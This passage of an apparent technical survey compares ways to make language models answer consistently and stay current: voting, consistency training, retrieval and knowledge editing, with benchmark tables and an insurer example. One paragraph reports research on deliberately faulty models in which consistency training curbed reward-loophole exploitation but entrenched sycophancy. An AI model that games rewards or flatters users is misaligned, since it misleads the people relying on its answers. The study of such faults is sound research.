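| Flan-T5 XL | 26.5 → 66.3 | 27.9 → 28.1 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 24.9 → 10.3 | 40.1 → 44.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13.6 → 9.8 | 43.2 → 40.6 |
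| OPT-6.7B | 13.3 → 7.2 | 37.8 → 40.1 |

Only the two models with instruction tuning became more consistent. In one example, Llama 2 wrote a paragraph about the chemistry of chilli peppers instead of choosing one of the options. Today's chat models follow instructions much better, so they would probably behave more like the models in the first two rows.

Some of the improvement comes from the test, which gives every wording the same list of candidates. Even two random picks from four options would match a quarter of the time. In real use, the model would draw up a new list for each wording, and the lists could differ. The test doesn't measure how often the final answers would agree in that case.

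Majority voting is a simpler alternative in which the model answers several paraphrases of a question and the system returns the most common answer. If a model answers yes to 70% of the wordings of a question, two users with randomly chosen wordings will get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the system takes a vote over five random wordings for each user, the result is yes 84% of the time, and the users get different answers 27% of the time. If the model answers yes to 95% of wordings, voting cuts disagreement from 9.5% to about 0.2%. Voting therefore works well when the model gives the same answer to nearly all wordings, and much less well when its answers are closer to evenly split.

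Ask-to-choose takes six model calls per question. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use the extra calls to create training data instead. They have a capable model such as GPT-4 choose among candidate answers that include the known correct one, then fine-tune smaller models on the results. They report that the tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B were more than twice as consistent as the originals.

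### Looking the answer up

A system with retrieval searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches in the prompt. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, compared this with editing and fine-tuning on 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, all more recent than the models' training data. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, were:

| Method | Facts before 2024 | New facts, one date | New facts, several dates | Commonsense |
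|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 45.5 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 44.9 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 42.6 |
| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 46.5 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 40.3 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 45.4 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 50.6 |

No editing method beat the unedited model on new facts with one date. ROME and MEMIT also erased many older facts, as they had in earlier tests with long series of edits. Chronos, the paper's own method, retrieves facts close to the date in the question, arranges them on a timeline and adds older events stored in the model. Retrieval had an advantage in this test because its collection contained the facts being tested.

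The poor score of plain retrieval on older facts is weak evidence against retrieval in general, because the prompt restricted the model to the retrieved facts, which all dated from 2024 or 2025. A prompt that let the model fall back on its own knowledge might have avoided most of the drop in score.

The paper also reports, based on a single case, that an edited model gives the latest value whatever date the question mentions. After WISE was used to add successive holders of the title of world's richest person, the model answered "Elon Musk" for five different dates, although the correct answer for three of them was Bernard Arnault or Jeff Bezos. But Musk also held the title at the start of 2024, so the unedited model may well have given the same answer. WISE's overall score suggests its edits changed very little.

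ROME and MEMIT are likely to have trouble with facts that change over time. In "the world's richest person on March 5, 2024", the date comes after the subject and can't affect its key, so the edited layer returns the same value for every date. Retrieval can keep the old and new facts side by side, each with its own date.

But retrieval is also sensitive to wording. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measured how many documents two paraphrases shared when the system fetched five for each. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the shared documents made up 32.5% of all those fetched for a pair, or two to three of the five.

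When Llama-3.1-8B generated the answers, the agreement score on TriviaQA was 77.8. It rose to 88.5 when every paraphrase of a question got the same documents, so differences in retrieval accounted for about half of the shortfall from 100. On the other five datasets, their share was between a quarter and about two fifths. The paper's remedy is to train the answering model with reinforcement learning that rewards each answer for being similar to the answers for other paraphrases of the same question. The reward can also include accuracy when the correct answer is known.

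### Do locality tests detect side effects?

Choosing between editing and its alternatives depends on how much damage an edit does elsewhere. In their critique of locality tests, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch, repeating this with different values of the constant that protects old facts, so the amount of damage should have varied widely. They compared the usual locality scores with the share of unrelated questions on which the model's most probable next token stayed the same.

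| Protection constant | CounterFact, usual score | CounterFact, same top token | zsRE, usual score | zsRE, same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 15,000 (standard) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

The usual scores hardly reflected the change. On zsRE, the score rose after editing, even though the standard edit had changed the top token on more than half of the unrelated questions.

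The choice of test can also change which method scores higher. On zsRE, AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on the usual locality score, 45.3 to 43.3, but it kept the same top token on 32.6% of unrelated questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT.

The new measure can count a change in wording as lost knowledge. An edited model might start its answer with "MIT" instead of "The", which changes the top token but not the fact. This probably happened on zsRE, where exact matches with the short reference answers rose from 0.2% to about 5% after editing. The top-token figures therefore overstate how much knowledge the model lost, while the usual scores can miss real damage.

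Training for consistency has side effects that neither measure would reveal. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied it to models that researchers had deliberately given faults. It suppressed some brittle faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a reward, but strengthened more coherent ones, especially sycophancy. A model that always agrees with the user may already be consistent across paraphrases of one request, so training on those paraphrases does not penalize this agreement. Pres and colleagues instead suggest pairing requests that differ in the user's stated opinion, which would make sycophancy count as inconsistency.

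### How the options compare with editing

| | Editing with MEMIT or AlphaEdit | Consistency training | Ask-to-choose | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | One prompt and answer per fact | Hundreds or thousands of paraphrased questions, preferably with answers | None | An up-to-date document collection |
| Compute | Seconds per fact | Typically a few GPU-hours for a small model | Six model calls per question | A search and a longer prompt per question |
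| Access to weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Main risk | Damage to other answers, which grows with each edit | Collapse to one answer, or stronger sycophancy | Less consistent answers from models that follow instructions poorly | Different documents for different wordings |
| Best suited to | One fact | A general habit | A habit, if the model knows the answer | Many facts, or facts that change |

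Editing's advantage over fine-tuning is clearest when the developer has little data and wants few side effects. Park and Jo compared MEMIT with a constrained form of fine-tuning in the diffusion model LLaDA. The two methods had roughly the same effect on unrelated facts, but the MEMIT edits carried over to paraphrases substantially better. Editing took 8.7 seconds per fact in LLaDA and 4.5 in Dream, another diffusion model. Gao and colleagues got near-perfect paraphrase scores from fine-tuning, but they trained on dozens of rewordings of each fact, and the training changed many unrelated answers.

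### One outdated fact and one unreliable yes or no

Suppose an insurer uses an open model with 8 billion parameters to check claims. The model still names the previous head of the insurance regulator as the current one. It also changes its answer about whether a policy covers a claim when staff rephrase the instruction.

Ask-to-choose can't fix the outdated name, because the model would probably put the old name in every candidate answer. A MEMIT edit would take seconds, but such edits often fail on paraphrases in realistic tests, especially when the model reasons first. Retrieval would work, but for a single fact the insurer can just add a sentence to the standing prompt with the new name and the appointment date. The date lets the model still give the old name when asked about last year. Editing makes more sense if the insurer has to hand the model to others who will write their own prompts.

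The model's switches between yes and no don't come from a single stored fact, so ROME and MEMIT have nothing to edit. Retrieval can supply the policy document, but a model can still give different answers when it has the same document each time. If the insurer controls the instruction, the easiest fix is to use the same wording for every claim. It should choose that wording by testing several on claims with known outcomes, because a fixed instruction can also produce answers that are consistently wrong.

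If staff need to write their own instructions, the insurer can have the model answer several rewordings and take the most common answer, or it can train the model. A few hundred paraphrase pairs with correct answers may be enough for training, as they were for MedGemma. SCS would be cheaper but probably less effective. Whichever it chooses, the insurer should check that the change hasn't made the model approve every claim.

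If the insurer changes the weights to fix both faults, it should train first and edit afterwards. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, fine-tuning after editing reduced the edits' success by an average of 38% when it updated the whole model and 29% when it used LoRA.
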